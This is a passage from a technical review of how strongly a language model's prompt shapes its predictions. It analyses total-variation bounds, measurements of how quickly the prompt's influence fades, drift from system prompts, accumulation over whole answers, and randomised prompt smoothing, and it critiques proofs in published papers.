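after two, where h is close to ln((P + i)/P). With g = 1, P = 20 and i = 1,980, the differences after one, two and three layers are 0.010, 0.066 and 0.27, even though only 1% of the attention goes to the prompt. In layer L, the leading term contains (ln i)^(L − 1), so the recursion alone can't give a bound without the logarithms. The simplified model folds normalisation and feed-forward networks into the gains, however, and does not show that a trained transformer retains its prompt this long.

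### Where the bound becomes informative

The bound constrains TV only when t is far above P × exp(D). Xiang measured D in Pythia-160m, an open model with 12 layers. Before training, the median D was about 2 and the maximum was 4.3, so exp(D) was below 100. After training, the median was 17 to 18 in the first three layers, which puts exp(D) above 10 million, and D was at least 69 in deeper layers. With P = 20 and exp(D) = 10⁷, t has to be far above 2 × 10⁸ tokens, but Pythia's context holds only 2,048.

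The logarithms alone would make the bound vacuous at any realistic length. With 12 layers, P = 20 and a constant C of only 1, the bound stays above 1 until t reaches about 7 × 10²⁰ tokens.

A large spread also lets a model look something up in a long text. To give one token half of its attention among 10,000 others with equal scores, a head has to score that token about 9.2 higher, the natural logarithm of 10,000. A spread of 17 is enough for more than 20 million tokens. The theorem covers every text, including one that ends by asking for the first word of the prompt. If a model answers this question almost perfectly after 10,000 tokens, the TV between two prompts with different first words is close to 1, as with the capitals of France and Japan, and any valid bound at that length must be at least as large.

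### Measured fading in hidden states

Xiang measured how fast the difference fades in small models from the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families. The two prompts in each pair differed by one word, by paraphrase, by translation from English into French, or in their entire content, with 100 pairs for each type of change. Xiang followed each pair with the same eight Wikipedia passages and fitted a power law in which the difference is proportional to t^−α, where t is the amount of text after the prompt. Ten times as much text then shrinks the difference by a factor of 10 if α = 1, about 4 if α = 0.6, and about 2 if α = 0.3. The table gives α near the top of each network, averaged over the four types of change.

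| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | 0.36 | 0.66 |
| Pythia-1b | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | not measured | 0.55 |

Beyond the first few layers, α was generally between 0.2 and 0.5 before training and between 0.55 and 0.7 after. The untrained models retained the difference for longer because of relay. In the later layers of untrained Pythia-160m, relay barely faded and accounted for 73% to 97% of the remaining difference. Training weakened relay within roughly the first billion tokens.

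A larger edit produced a larger initial difference, but the size of the edit hardly affected how fast the difference faded. In the trained Pythia-160m, α was 0.69 for a one-word change and 0.70 for two unrelated sentences. The difference faded somewhat more slowly for translations (0.65) and paraphrases (0.59).

The text after the prompt also affects α. When Xiang used Wikipedia sentences in random order, α in the last layer of the trained Pythia-1b fell from 0.60 to 0.48 for one-word changes and from 0.52 to 0.41 for paraphrases. Xiang suggests, without testing it, that coherent text gives the model more relevant recent material to attend to.

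Good prediction also requires some fading. According to *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (2026), how much a word helps to predict a later one falls roughly as 1/d, where d is the distance between them. A model that learns this pattern should rely less on a distant prompt. Learning this pattern can't be the only cause of fading, since the prompt's influence also fades in untrained models, which have learned nothing about language.

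These exponents describe distances between hidden states, which may shrink at a different rate from TV. They also describe only the part of the difference that is the same whatever text follows. The full difference faded more slowly in the deeper layers of trained Pythia-160m, with α between 0.52 and 0.57 instead of 0.58 to 0.67. In trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, fading slowed in every layer as the text approached 2,048 tokens, so extrapolating to longer texts is risky. As a rough guide, if TV followed the same power law with α = 0.6 and was 0.2 after 100 tokens, it would fall to 0.01 after about 15,000 tokens.

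### Measured fading in the output

Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026), in *Production and Perception in LLMs*, measured the effect on the model's predictions. They had Llama-3.1-8B write poems about 1,089 animals and pairs of animals after a prompt such as "Please write a poem about a hedgehog". They then gave the model the same poems, token by token, after other prompts, and compared the probabilities of the poems' tokens.

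Rewording the request ("I would like you to write a poem about…") changed a token's probability by 0.010 on average, and replacing it with a prompt that presented a finished poem and asked for a rating changed it by 0.034. Across four wordings of the request and three of the rating prompt, the average change was 0.010 to 0.024 between two requests and 0.028 to 0.040 between a request and a rating prompt. In all five models that Marklová and colleagues tested, changing the task had 1.5 to 2.1 times the effect of rewording it.

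Each change in the sampled token's probability is a lower bound on TV at that position, because TV is the largest change in the probability of any event, including the event that this token comes next. TV can be much larger than this bound. If each prompt spreads the probability evenly over 100 tokens and the two sets share no tokens, the sampled token's probability changes by only 0.01, while TV is 1.

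The effect of changing the prompt faded over the 100 tokens of each poem. For the original pair of prompts, the curves that Marklová and colleagues fitted fall from about 0.041 at the tenth token to 0.020 at the hundredth when the task changes, and from 0.011 to 0.008 when the request is only reworded. If attention were uniform, a 20-token prompt's share of it would fall by a factor of four over the same distance, so the measured effect faded more slowly than dilution alone would suggest. These figures are average changes, which also depend on how many tokens share the probability. That number may vary over the course of a poem, so TV may have fallen by a different factor.

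A hundred tokens are too few to tell whether the effect eventually disappears. The fitted long-run level for the change of task has a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.017. In two of the five models, Gemma-2-9b-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, changing the task still had a clearly larger effect than rewording the request.

### What the generated text preserves

In ordinary use, the model writes the text that follows the prompt, and a difference between prompts can survive in that text after its direct influence has faded. Xiang let models write freely after different prompts and trained a simple classifier to identify the prompt from a short stretch of the output. After 512 tokens, the classifier could still tell prompts in different languages apart with 81% accuracy for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 84% for Pythia-160m, compared with 50% for guessing. It could no longer detect a changed word, a paraphrase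 or a change of genre. When both prompts were followed by the same text, the language difference faded about as fast as a one-word change. The prompt therefore seems to set the language of the first words, with each later word following the language of the text before it.

This may help explain why some instructions last longer than others. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) reports that models broke prohibitions more often as the context grew, but continued to follow requirements, such as starting each reply with a status line. Each status line gives the model another example to copy, whereas obeying a prohibition leaves no visible example in the text. The decline is not inevitable, since one model, Gemma 4 31B, broke almost no rules in 363 trials.

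Developers often set a model's role in a system prompt, a text placed before the conversation. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024), pairs of models conversed, each with its own system prompt. The models drifted away from these instructions, which the paper linked to declining attention to the prompt. Such drift can become significant within eight rounds, according to the review in *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026).

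Newer models vary widely in how much they drift. *ContextEcho* (2026) found that in long coding sessions, Opus 5 drifted most from an assigned persona, Fable 5.1 drifted less, and GPT-6 drifted almost not at all. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), most of the newer models kept to their original goal in the basic test, although most models drifted more in longer simulations.

These studies track behaviour under one prompt over time. They don't compare two prompts followed by the same text, so they can't distinguish a weaker influence of the prompt from a stronger influence of the later text. *Drift No More?* (2025) uses KL divergence to compare full next-token distributions, but for a test model and a reference model given the same conversation, not for two prompts. According to the summary in *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026), the divergence settled at a stable level.

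### Restoring attention to the prompt

To test whether dilution causes the fading, Xiang added ln(n/P) to the attention scores that later tokens give to the prompt, where n is the number of tokens so far. If attention is otherwise uniform, the prompt's share of it then approaches one half as n grows, instead of zero. In the untrained Pythia-160m, this change reduced α near the top of the network from 0.35 to 0.06, so the difference almost stopped fading.

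In the trained model, the boost worked less well and made predictions worse. The table shows the effect of the boost at full and half strength and, as a control, the effect of boosting an equally long stretch of text just after the prompt. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text.

| Boost | α | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | – |
| Prompt, half strength | 0.48 | 2.6% |
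| Prompt, full strength | 0.25 | 16.1% |
| Control, half strength | 0.63 | 1.3% |
| Control, full strength | 0.53 | 10.3% |

The control shows that disturbing the model's attention alone does not produce the whole effect. Adjusting the boost separately for each attention head stopped the fading near the top of the trained network, but raised perplexity by at least 140%.

Xiang told Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct to answer only in French and had it write 2,048 tokens. A half-strength boost raised the share of answers entirely in French from 31% to 94%. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version, that share rose from 84% to between 94% and 100%. However, the share of answers that discussed the instruction itself in their second half also rose, from 19% to between 56% and 69%, partly because the test forced the model to keep writing after its story had ended.

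A constant boost of the same average strength worked as well for the larger model and caused less of this repetition. Without a boost, 78% of eight-turn conversations stayed in French throughout, compared with 84% to 91% with a boost that grew with the text's length and 84% to 88% with a constant boost. With only 32 conversations per setting, these differences were not statistically significant.

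## From one token to a whole answer

Users receive whole answers, so the distance between two distributions over whole answers matters to them. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the prompt and the answer so far. Two prompts can therefore produce nearly the same distribution at every token but very different distributions over answers.

### How differences accumulate

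Suppose that the TV between the two next-token distributions is at most e whenever the same text follows both prompts. Generate the two answers side by side, and draw each pair of tokens with the best coupling. While the answers are identical, the next two tokens differ with probability at most e, so all n tokens agree with probability at least (1 − e)^n. TV is the smallest probability of a difference over all couplings, which gives

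TV between n-token answers ≤ 1 − (1 − e)^n ≤ n × e.

For e = 0.01, the bound is 0.63 at 100 tokens and 0.99 at 500, while the simpler bound n × e reaches 1, the maximum possible TV, at 100 tokens. To guarantee a TV of at most 0.1 for a 500-token answer, e would have to be about 0.0002, roughly one-fiftieth of the average shift Wu and Xu measured when they changed only the batch size.

The limit e does not have to hold for every history. *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (2026) compares a distribution over texts with an approximation of it by switching, one token at a time, from the original to the approximation. Each switch changes how a single token is drawn, so it adds only the average TV at that token, over histories drawn from the original distribution. The TV between whole texts is therefore at most the sum of these averages. For two prompts, a history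 with a large TV adds little if the model rarely writes it.

Fading slows the accumulation but does not stop it. If e(i) is the TV at the i-th token, the bound becomes 1 − (1 − e(1)) × … × (1 − e(n)). If the TV is 0.05 at the first token and then falls as i^−0.6, about as fast as the hidden-state differences that Xiang measured in trained models, the bound is 0.50 after 100 tokens and 0.85 after 1,000. Without fading, it would be 0.99 after 100. For the bound to stay below a fixed value less than 1 however long the answer is, the exponent must be less than −1, and all the rates Xiang measured were slower than that. A bound from randomising the prompt avoids this accumulation if one random alteration is used for the whole answer, because the data-processing inequality then applies to all the tokens together.

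The true TV can equal the bound or be far below it. Suppose the model never produces a certain rare token under one prompt but produces it with probability 0.01 at every step under the other. The TV at each step is 0.01, and the TV between 100-token answers is the chance that the rare token appears at least once, which is 0.63 and equals the bound. Now suppose every token is a coin toss, with a 50% chance of heads under one prompt and 51% under the other. The TV at each step is again 0.01, but it grows to only 0.08 after 100 tokens and 0.18 after 500, because random variation in the number of heads hides most of the difference.

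These examples show why TV has no chain rule. The TV at each step is the same in both, but the totals differ by a factor of eight. KL does have a chain rule, which can give a better bound on TV. In the coin example, each toss adds 0.0002 of KL, or 0.02 over 100 tosses, so by Pinsker's inequality the TV is at most 0.10. In the rare-token example, the same calculation gives a bound of 0.71, slightly worse than the coupling bound.

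### Different text with the same meaning

Any difference in wording counts as a complete difference in the TV between answers, so "Tokyo is the capital" and "The capital is Tokyo" are as distinct as a right answer and a wrong one. The coupling argument is equally strict, since it has no step that makes two answers match again after their first mismatch.

Most users care about some property of the answer, such as its final number or whether a program runs. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) accordingly counts an output as acceptable if its distance from the correct one is within a tolerance. For code, the distance can be the number of failed tests. If the generated program passes its tests 90% of the time under either prompt, the TV between the pass/fail results is zero, even if the two prompts never produce the same program. A TV near 1 between answers is therefore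 weak evidence that such properties differ.

### Estimating the distance between answers

Instead of counting answers, almost all of which are unique, Price and colleagues use the probabilities that the model gives to each one. TV is the sum of p(x) − q(x) over all answers x that are more likely under p, and dividing and multiplying by p(x) turns this sum into an average:

TV(p, q) = average of max(0, 1 − q(x)/p(x)), over answers x drawn from p.

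One can estimate the total variation between two prompts' answer distributions by drawing answers under one prompt and adding up the log probabilities of each answer's tokens under both. An answer with a log probability of −200.0 under its own prompt and −200.5 under the other is exp(−0.5), or 0.61, times as likely under the other prompt, so it contributes 1 − 0.61 = 0.39 to the average. An answer that is more likely under the other prompt contributes 0. Since every contribution lies between 0 and 1, 600 answers are enough for an error of at most 0.05 with 90% confidence, whatever their length. Price and colleagues developed the method to compare services, but it needs only the two sets of probabilities, so it works equally well for two prompts.

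The number of queries needed depends on what the interface returns. In the table, n is the length of the answer, ε is the permitted error, σ is the relative standard deviation of the noise in the returned probabilities, and K is the largest number of tokens with positive probability at any step. Each query returns one next-token distribution or one sampled token. The formulas omit constants and logarithmic factors.

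| Access | Queries | For n = 500 and ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact logits | n/ε² | 200,000 |
| Noisy logits | (n + n²σ²)/ε² | 236,000 if σ = 0.019 |
| Samples only | n²K/ε² | 2 billion if K = 20 |

Price and colleagues prove that no method with exact logits can do better by more than a constant factor. For methods that use samples, their lower bound is about nK/ε² queries, so a method that needs fewer queries by a factor of n may still exist. The best earlier method for samples needed on the order of n³m/ε⁵ queries, where m is the vocabulary size.

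Estimating an answer's probability from samples takes many samples because the experimenter has to estimate the probability of every token in the answer, including the rare ones, and the errors multiply. In the texts that Price and colleagues generated, the least likely token typically had a probability of about 0.0008. Seeing such a token once takes, on average, more than a thousand samples at that position.

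### Identical weights on two serving engines

Price and colleagues applied the method to vLLM and SGLang, two programs that run language models. Both used the same Qwen3-0.6B weights and sampled from the 20 most likely tokens. Each generated 512 texts of 500 tokens from a prompt asking for a story about a robot learning to paint. The TV between the two distributions of stories was 0.586.

About half of this distance came from stories containing a token that was outside one engine's top 20 and so had zero probability there. The rest came from small differences at many tokens. A token's log probability typically differed by about 0.05 between the engines, which changes its probability by about 5%. If 500 such differences are independent, they typically add up to about 1.1, which makes a story about three times as likely on one engine as on the other.

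The estimate also depended heavily on the settings:

| What varied | Estimated distance |
|---|---|
| Number of tokens available for sampling: 5, 20, 100 | 0.86, 0.59, 0.45 |
| Batch size for scoring the stories: 256, 512, 1,024 | 0.36, 0.59, 0.42 |
| Prompt: coding task, story | 0.37, 0.59 |

The figures for batches of 256 and 1,024 are not exact TVs, because Price and colleagues rescored the original stories instead of generating new ones. In a separate run, the distance rose from 0.54 at 500 tokens to 0.68 at 2,000, although memory limits account for part of the increase.

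In an appendix, Price and colleagues examine why the prompt matters, using the two extremes among six prompts. The tokens of the code had an average probability of 0.70, compared with 0.54 for the story. For tokens of the same probability, the engines differed equally on both prompts, typically by about 0.09 × (1 − probability) in log probability. High-probability tokens therefore differ less between engines, and they are also less likely to drop out of the top 20. Price and colleagues call this observation suggestive because it rests on two prompts.

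Even a single engine can return slightly different probabilities for the same query. With some attention software, this happens only when the query is batched with other requests that vary. The relative standard deviation was about 0.0003 when scoring used the same batches as generation, but 0.019 for vLLM with batches of 256.

Because of this noise, even two identical prompts appear to have a nonzero TV between them. If the errors at different tokens are independent, scoring 500-token answers once under each prompt gives an apparent TV of about 0.2 for σ = 0.019 and 0.004 for σ = 0.0003. An experimenter can't detect a prompt effect smaller than this. Averaging 16 repeated scores reduces the apparent TV by a factor of about four.

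Averaging does not remove systematic differences between serving conditions. If an experimenter runs one prompt on vLLM and the other on SGLang, a TV of 0.5 may be due entirely to the engines. Both prompts need to run with the same engine, batch size and sampling cut-off. The texts also have to be scored with the same computation that generated them. SGLang's built-in function for scoring a finished text gave zero probability to 37% of the texts SGLang had generated, so Price and colleagues replayed each text through the engine token by token.

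### Close next tokens, distant sequences

In *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization*, Mohri, Sanford and colleagues (2026) measured both distances on the same pairs of models. They trained small transformers on sequences of 1,024 bits, in which each bit was 1 with probability 1/3 in the first half and 2/3 in the second. Models A and B differed only in the random seed for training. A third, "robust" model also learned to handle sequences chosen by an adversary. A fourth learned to predict each bit from the share of 1s so far.

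| Pair of models | Average next-token TV | TV over 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.016 | 0.42 |
| Robust model and A | 0.020 | 0.76 |
| Robust model and B | 0.030 | 0.69 |
| Share-of-1s model and A | 0.153 | 1.00 |

Models A and B look the same when compared token by token, but an observer who saw a whole sequence could tell which of them had produced it 71% of the time. The robust model is closer to A than to B in next-token TV but further from A in sequence TV, so a pair of models with a smaller average next-token TV can have a larger sequence TV. The sequence estimates come from 128 sampled sequences and have margins of error of about 0.03 or less, too small to explain the reversal.

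Adding up the TV between A and B over 1,024 tokens gives a bound of 16, which is useless because TV can't exceed 1. KL divergence again gives a tighter bound. If the two models' predictions had a TV of 0.0156 at every position, with probabilities near 1/3 and 2/3, the KL over the whole sequence would be about 0.56, and Pinsker's inequality would limit the TV to 0.53. A and B differ in their weights, not their prompts, but differences caused by a prompt accumulate the same way.

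### Reasoning chains

Many models write out their reasoning in a chain of thought before they give a final answer. The added text cannot reduce the TV between whole outputs, because cutting off the end of a text cannot increase TV. The final answer could still become more stable if the reasoning corrects small differences along the way.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, analyse this possibility. They represent the prompt by a single vector x and the state of the reasoning after step k by a vector h(k), which starts at 0 and follows the rule h(k) = f(h(k − 1), x). Their main assumption is that f is Lipschitz:

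‖f(h, x) − f(h′, x′)‖ ≤ γ‖h − h′‖ + C‖x − x′‖, with γ below 1.

Because γ is below 1, each step shrinks the difference it inherits from the previous step. If a change in the prompt moves x by a distance D, the difference after K steps is at most

(A × γ^K + C × (1 − γ^K)/(1 − γ)) × D,

where A × D is the largest possible difference after the first step. In the 2026 conference version, Wang and colleagues describe two routes for the perturbation. The part in the reasoning state shrinks by a factor of γ at every step, while the prompt itself stays in view and adds a new difference each time. As K grows, the bound approaches C × D/(1 − γ).

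The bound does not support either of Wang and colleagues' conclusions: that more reasoning steps reduce the effect of a perturbation, and that even an infinitely long chain cannot remove it. Both chains start from the same state, so the difference after one step is at most C × D, and A is therefore at most C. This means the bound rises with every step. With γ = 0.5 and A = C = 1, it is 1.5 × D after one step, 1.75 × D after two, and approaches 2 × D.

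An effect can disappear even if its upper bound stays above zero. However, shrinking the inherited difference does not guarantee that it disappears. For example, the function f(h, x) = γh + Cx satisfies the assumption, but its difference settles at exactly C × D/(1 − γ).

Wang and colleagues gave four models between 11 and 29 prompts per dataset, collected from three prompt-optimisation methods. Their measure of fluctuation, like Errica and colleagues' sensitivity, is a rescaled entropy. It is 0 if all prompts lead to the same answer and 1 if every prompt leads to a different one. The table covers MATH (competition problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

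| Model | MATH accuracy | MATH fluctuation | GPQA accuracy | GPQA fluctuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b | 14.2% | 0.475 | 17.5% | 0.509 |
| Llama3.1-8b | 45.8% | 0.366 | 26.6% | 0.467 |
| Llama-R1-8b | 64.8% | 0.158 | 28.5% | 0.371 |
| Qwen3-8b | 77.2% | 0.097 | 37.3% | 0.214 |

Qwen3-8b received 13 prompts for MATH. If one answer differs from the other twelve, the fluctuation is 0.11, and Qwen3-8b's average was slightly lower. The two models trained for long reasoning, Llama-R1-8b and Qwen3-8b, were the most stable, but they were also the most accurate, and a model that usually finds the right answer will usually repeat it.

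Fluctuation generally fell as the number of reasoning steps increased, though one-step answers, mostly to easy questions, were also stable. When Wang and colleagues told the models to use a fixed number of steps, from 1 to 16, fluctuation fell as the number rose and then levelled off. They pooled all models and datasets, so some of the decline may reflect which models write longer chains. The levelling-off fits their account, but it would also occur if some prompts led to different readings of the question.

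The assumption that γ is below 1 is hard to defend for real models. Wang and colleagues estimated γ by treating their bound as an equality and fitting it to the measured differences, which gave values between 0.014 and 0.896. These values describe the typical case, but a Lipschitz constant has to cover the worst case. The estimates for Llama3.1-8b ranged from 0.014 on GPQA to 0.476 on MATH, although a single constant would have to hold for both.

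The mathematical form of the model is also doubtful. A language model passes its reasoning from one step to the next as tokens. At temperature 0, which Wang and colleagues used, the chosen token changes abruptly when the two highest logits swap places, so no finite Lipschitz constant applies there. A transformer also attends to all its earlier steps, not just the latest state, so an early difference can still directly affect later steps throughout the chain.

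Wang and colleagues derive a formula for γ only for a simplified layer with linear attention, which omits softmax. In this formula, γ grows with the lengths of the input and state vectors. In the real models, these lengths were at least about 40 and 140. At those lengths, the formula gives a γ below 1 only if another factor, which depends on the training data, is below about 1/11,000. They did not measure that factor. The formula led to a method for choosing prompts that favors those with short vectors. With Llama3.1-8b, this method reached 32.3% accuracy on GPQA, compared with 27.6% for the best competing method. With Qwen3-8b, it only matched the best competitor on both MATH and GPQA.

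Altering the reasoning itself is a more direct test of whether later steps shrink a difference. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) inserted five kinds of disturbance into the reasoning of 13 models. Mathematical errors did the most damage, lowering the accuracy of small models by 50% to 60%, so the difference often affected their final answers.

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, found more recovery in open-weight reasoning models. They interrupted the models' reasoning on mathematics, science and logic tasks with seven kinds of changes. The models usually recovered, larger ones more reliably, though less well from early changes. Recovery could more than triple the length of the reasoning. Paraphrasing the reasoning shortened it instead and lowered accuracy, apparently because it removed expressions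 of doubt that help a model notice mistakes.

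## Replacing prompt tokens at random

Randomly altering the prompt before the model reads it gives a bound that doesn't depend on the model's weights. The simplest such mechanism, which Cen and colleagues analyse, replaces each token with probability b and otherwise leaves it unchanged. It draws each replacement from a fixed distribution Q, such as the uniform distribution over the vocabulary.

### A bound for any weights

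Take two prompts X and X′ of equal length that differ in k tokens. To couple their altered versions, decide once for each position whether to replace the token, apply the decision to both prompts, and put the same random token into both. Each altered prompt, looked at alone, then has the right distribution. Positions where the prompts had the same token still match. The k other positions match only if the mechanism replaces all of them, which happens with probability b^k. Since TV is at most the probability that a coupled pair differs,

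TV(T(.|X), T(.|X′)) ≤ 1 − b^k ≤ k(1 − b).

The second inequality holds because the chance that at least one of the k tokens survives is at most the sum of their individual chances. By the data-processing inequality, the randomised model's predictions are at least as close:

TV(R(.|X), R(.|X′)) ≤ 1 − b^k.

This bound holds for a model of any size at any temperature, including one that users can reach only through an interface. It also holds for greedy decoding if the program draws one altered prompt and takes the model's top token for it. It does not hold if the program averages the predictions for many altered prompts and takes the top token of the average, because a small shift in the average can swap the two leading tokens. Voting defences therefore require the top token to have a clear lead.

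No smaller bound is possible without information about the model. Suppose Q never produces any of the tokens on which the prompts differ, and a model says "yes" exactly when it sees at least one of the k tokens found only in X. It then says "yes" with probability 1 − b^k after X and never after X′. The exact TV can be very hard to compute for more general mechanisms that treat positions independently. *Approximating the Total Variation Distance between Gaussians* (Bhattacharyya, Feng and Srivastava, 2025) describes a proof that an efficient exact method could also be used to count the solutions of any logical formula efficiently, which is widely thought impossible.

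The coupling works only because both prompts draw their replacements from the same distribution. An earlier version of Cen and colleagues' paper stated the bound k(1 − b) for a mechanism that replaces each token with one of its own synonyms. If "big" can become "large" or "huge" and "small" can become "little" or "tiny", two prompts that differ in this word can never become the same altered prompt, so the TV between T(.|X) and T(.|X′) is 1 for every b. The later version uses a single distribution for all tokens.

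The bound also depends on Hamming distance, which can be large after a single insertion because every later token shifts. Deleting tokens at random instead of replacing them avoids this problem. If X′ is X with one extra token, and the coupling deletes the same shared tokens from both, the altered prompts match whenever the extra token is deleted. The bound is then 1 − b, where b is the probability of deleting each token.

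### The cost in accuracy

A large b limits the effect of edits by replacing most of the prompt at random. The table shows the bound on TV for one and five changed tokens, and the effect on a 20-token prompt.

| b | Bound, one changed token | Bound, five changed tokens | Chance that the prompt stays intact | Average number of tokens kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.975 | above 0.9999 | 60% | 19.5 |
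| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.99999 | 12% | 18 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.97 | one in a million | 10 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.41 | practically zero | 2 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.05 | practically zero | 0.2 |

Randomising leaves an n-token prompt unchanged with probability at least (1 − b)^n, so the TV between the original and randomised models' next-token distributions on that prompt is at most 1 − (1 − b)^n. For b = 0.025 and n = 20, this bound is about 0.40.

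The two guarantees can't both be strong, because their bounds add up to at least 1. One edit can move the randomised model's distribution by at most 1 − b, but the bound on how far the randomisation moves the original model's distribution is at least b. The actual distance from the original may be smaller than its bound, because many tokens in a prompt hardly matter, but it is large when the answer depends on a single word. At b = 0.9, the mechanism replaces the country in "The capital of France is" nine times out of ten, so no model that reads the randomised prompt can reliably name the right capital for both France and Japan.

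### One draw or a fresh draw for every token

If the program alters the prompt once and generates the entire answer from the altered version, the TV between whole answers is also at most 1 − b^k, whatever their length. But one unlucky draw then spoils the whole answer. If the mechanism changes "France" to "Peru", every sentence may be about Peru.

Cen and colleagues' algorithm instead alters the prompt and the text generated so far again before every token. If the text so far is the same for both prompts, the next-token distributions are within 1 − b^k of each other, but the differences accumulate. The coupling argument for whole answers gives a bound of

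1 − b^(kn)

after n tokens. With b = 0.9 and one changed token, it rises from 0.10 for the first token to 0.65 after ten tokens and 0.99997 after 100.

Some models reach this bound. Suppose a model writes "A" when its input contains the word found only in X, "B" when its input contains the word found only in X′, and "C" otherwise. Each fresh draw gives the word another 10% chance of surviving, and a single "A" or "B" in the answer shows whether the prompt was X or X′. With fresh draws, b would have to be about 0.999 to keep the TV between 100-token answers below 0.1.

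### What the theorems compare

Cen and colleagues designed their method to improve extrapolation, meaning prediction on prompts outside the training data. Their theorems therefore compare two models at one prompt, not one model at two prompts. The extrapolation uncertainty at distance δ is the largest TV, at any prompt within δ of a training prompt, between two models of the same class that give identical distributions on every training prompt. Two training runs of one architecture are an example of models of the same class. Cen and colleagues call a class extrapolable if this uncertainty is zero at every distance, which means the training data fully determine the models' predictions.

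Theorem 1 concerns model classes that are already extrapolable. Randomising preserves this property if, whenever two randomised models agree on the training prompts, the original models agree there too. The paper's supplement gives an example that meets this condition, but the example requires probabilities that are linear in a fixed set of features, which softmax models generally don't have.

Theorem 2 concerns the largest disagreement between two models at any prompt, however far from the training data. It uses the mechanism's Dobrushin coefficient, α(T), which here is the largest TV between T(.|X) and T(.|X′) for any two prompts. According to the proof, the randomised models' largest disagreement is at most 2α(T) times that of the original models. Averaging over altered prompts never increases the largest disagreement, so the theorem gives a tighter bound only if α(T) is below ½. Two 20-token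 prompts can differ at every position, which makes α(T) as large as 1 − b^20 if Q never produces their tokens. This is below ½ only if b exceeds 0.966, in which case the mechanism keeps fewer than one of the 20 tokens on average.

Theorem 3 limits the extrapolation uncertainty using only the mechanism and the distance δ, whatever the original models are. For an unseen prompt X′, let X* be the training prompt whose altered versions are most similar to those of X′, and let η be the TV between T(.|X*) and T(.|X′). The stated limit is the largest η for any prompt within δ of the training data, which for random replacement is at most δ(1 − b). (Theorem 4 covers mechanisms that treat an unseen prompt exactly like some training prompt, which makes η zero.)

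### Errors in the proofs

The limit in Theorem 3 should be twice as large. Each randomised model's prediction changes by at most η between X* and X′. If two models make the same prediction at X*, their predictions can change in opposite directions and differ by up to 2η at X′. If their predictions at X* already differ by up to ε, as those of separately trained models might, the limit is 2η + ε.

Cen and colleagues prove that the models' probabilities for any single token differ by at most 2η at X′, then take the largest such difference to be the TV. But TV is the largest difference in probability over all sets of tokens, which can be greater. In the earlier four-token example, no token's probability changes by more than 0.20, while the TV is 0.25. Applying the same argument to sets of tokens repairs this step, but the factor of 2 remains. It appears in the last line of the proof but not in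 the theorem.

An example shows that the factor is necessary. Let b = 0.9, let every prompt be a single token, and let x be the only training prompt and x′ the new one. Q never produces x or x′. The table gives the probability of "yes" for two models that can answer only "yes" or "no".

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model at x | 0 | 1 |
| Original model at x′ | 1 | 0 |
| Original model at any replacement token | 5/9 | 4/9 |
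| Randomised model at x | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Randomised model at x′ | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The randomised models have the same next-token distribution on the training prompt x, but their distributions at x′ differ by 0.2 in total variation, even though η is 0.1. Each model's distribution changes by 0.1 between x and x′, so the bound on sensitivity to the prompt holds without the factor of 2.

The example also contradicts Cen and colleagues' claim, at the end of the proof of Proposition 2, that random replacement meets the condition of Theorem 1 if Q draws from outside the training data. In the example, Q does draw from outside the training data, and the randomised models agree at x, but the original models disagree completely.

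Proposition 2 limits α(T) to ℓ(1 − b) for a mechanism that alters only the last ℓ tokens, but this holds only if the prompts are identical before those tokens. If they differ earlier, the difference always remains, so the altered prompts never match and α(T) is 1. Such a mechanism would therefore give no protection against a changed instruction at the start of a long conversation.

With the factor of 2, the limit for a new prompt that differs from a training prompt in k tokens is 2(1 − b^k). This is below 1 only if b^k is above ½, which means at most six changed tokens at b = 0.9 and none at b = 0.5 or less. Most new prompts of ordinary length probably differ from every training text in more than six tokens.

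### Experiments with inserted synonyms

In their main experiments, Cen and colleagues inserted synonyms instead of replacing tokens. They trained three small models on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, with an intensity of 0.025, meaning that the mechanism inserted a synonym for 2.5% of tokens. The models then wrote 80-token continuations of passages from four datasets, given the first 20 tokens of each passage, or the first 35 for the story dataset WritingPrompts. The table gives Mauve scores, which measure how closely generated text resembles human text on a scale from 0 to 1. The first number in each cell is for standard training and the second is for the randomised model.

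| Model | WikiText-2 | WikiText-103 | WebText | WritingPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 0.83, 0.90 | 0.80, 0.87 | 0.44, 0.56 | 0.11, 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | 0.74, 0.89 | 0.74, 0.87 | 0.47, 0.57 | 0.10, 0.17 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 0.82, 0.87 | 0.82, 0.87 | 0.54, 0.58 | 0.14, 0.17 |

The randomised models scored higher in every case. They also beat four other training methods in every case except GPT-2 on WebText, where one of those methods reached 0.58. GPT-2 gained most on Wikipedia articles, so the improvement is not specific to unfamiliar text.

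The replacement bound does not explain these gains. At b = 0.025, it allows one changed token to move the randomised model by 0.975, and the corrected limit on the distance between two models is 1.95, which is vacuous because TV cannot exceed 1. Insertion offers even less protection than replacement because it keeps every original token. Every altered version of a prompt about France contains "France", so it can match an altered version of the same prompt about Japan only if the mechanism treats "Japan" as a synonym for one of the prompt's words. Otherwise, the TV between the two distributions of altered prompts is 1 at any intensity. The distributions can overlap when the differing words are synonyms, since adding "large" to a prompt with "big" can give the same text as adding "big" to a prompt with "large".

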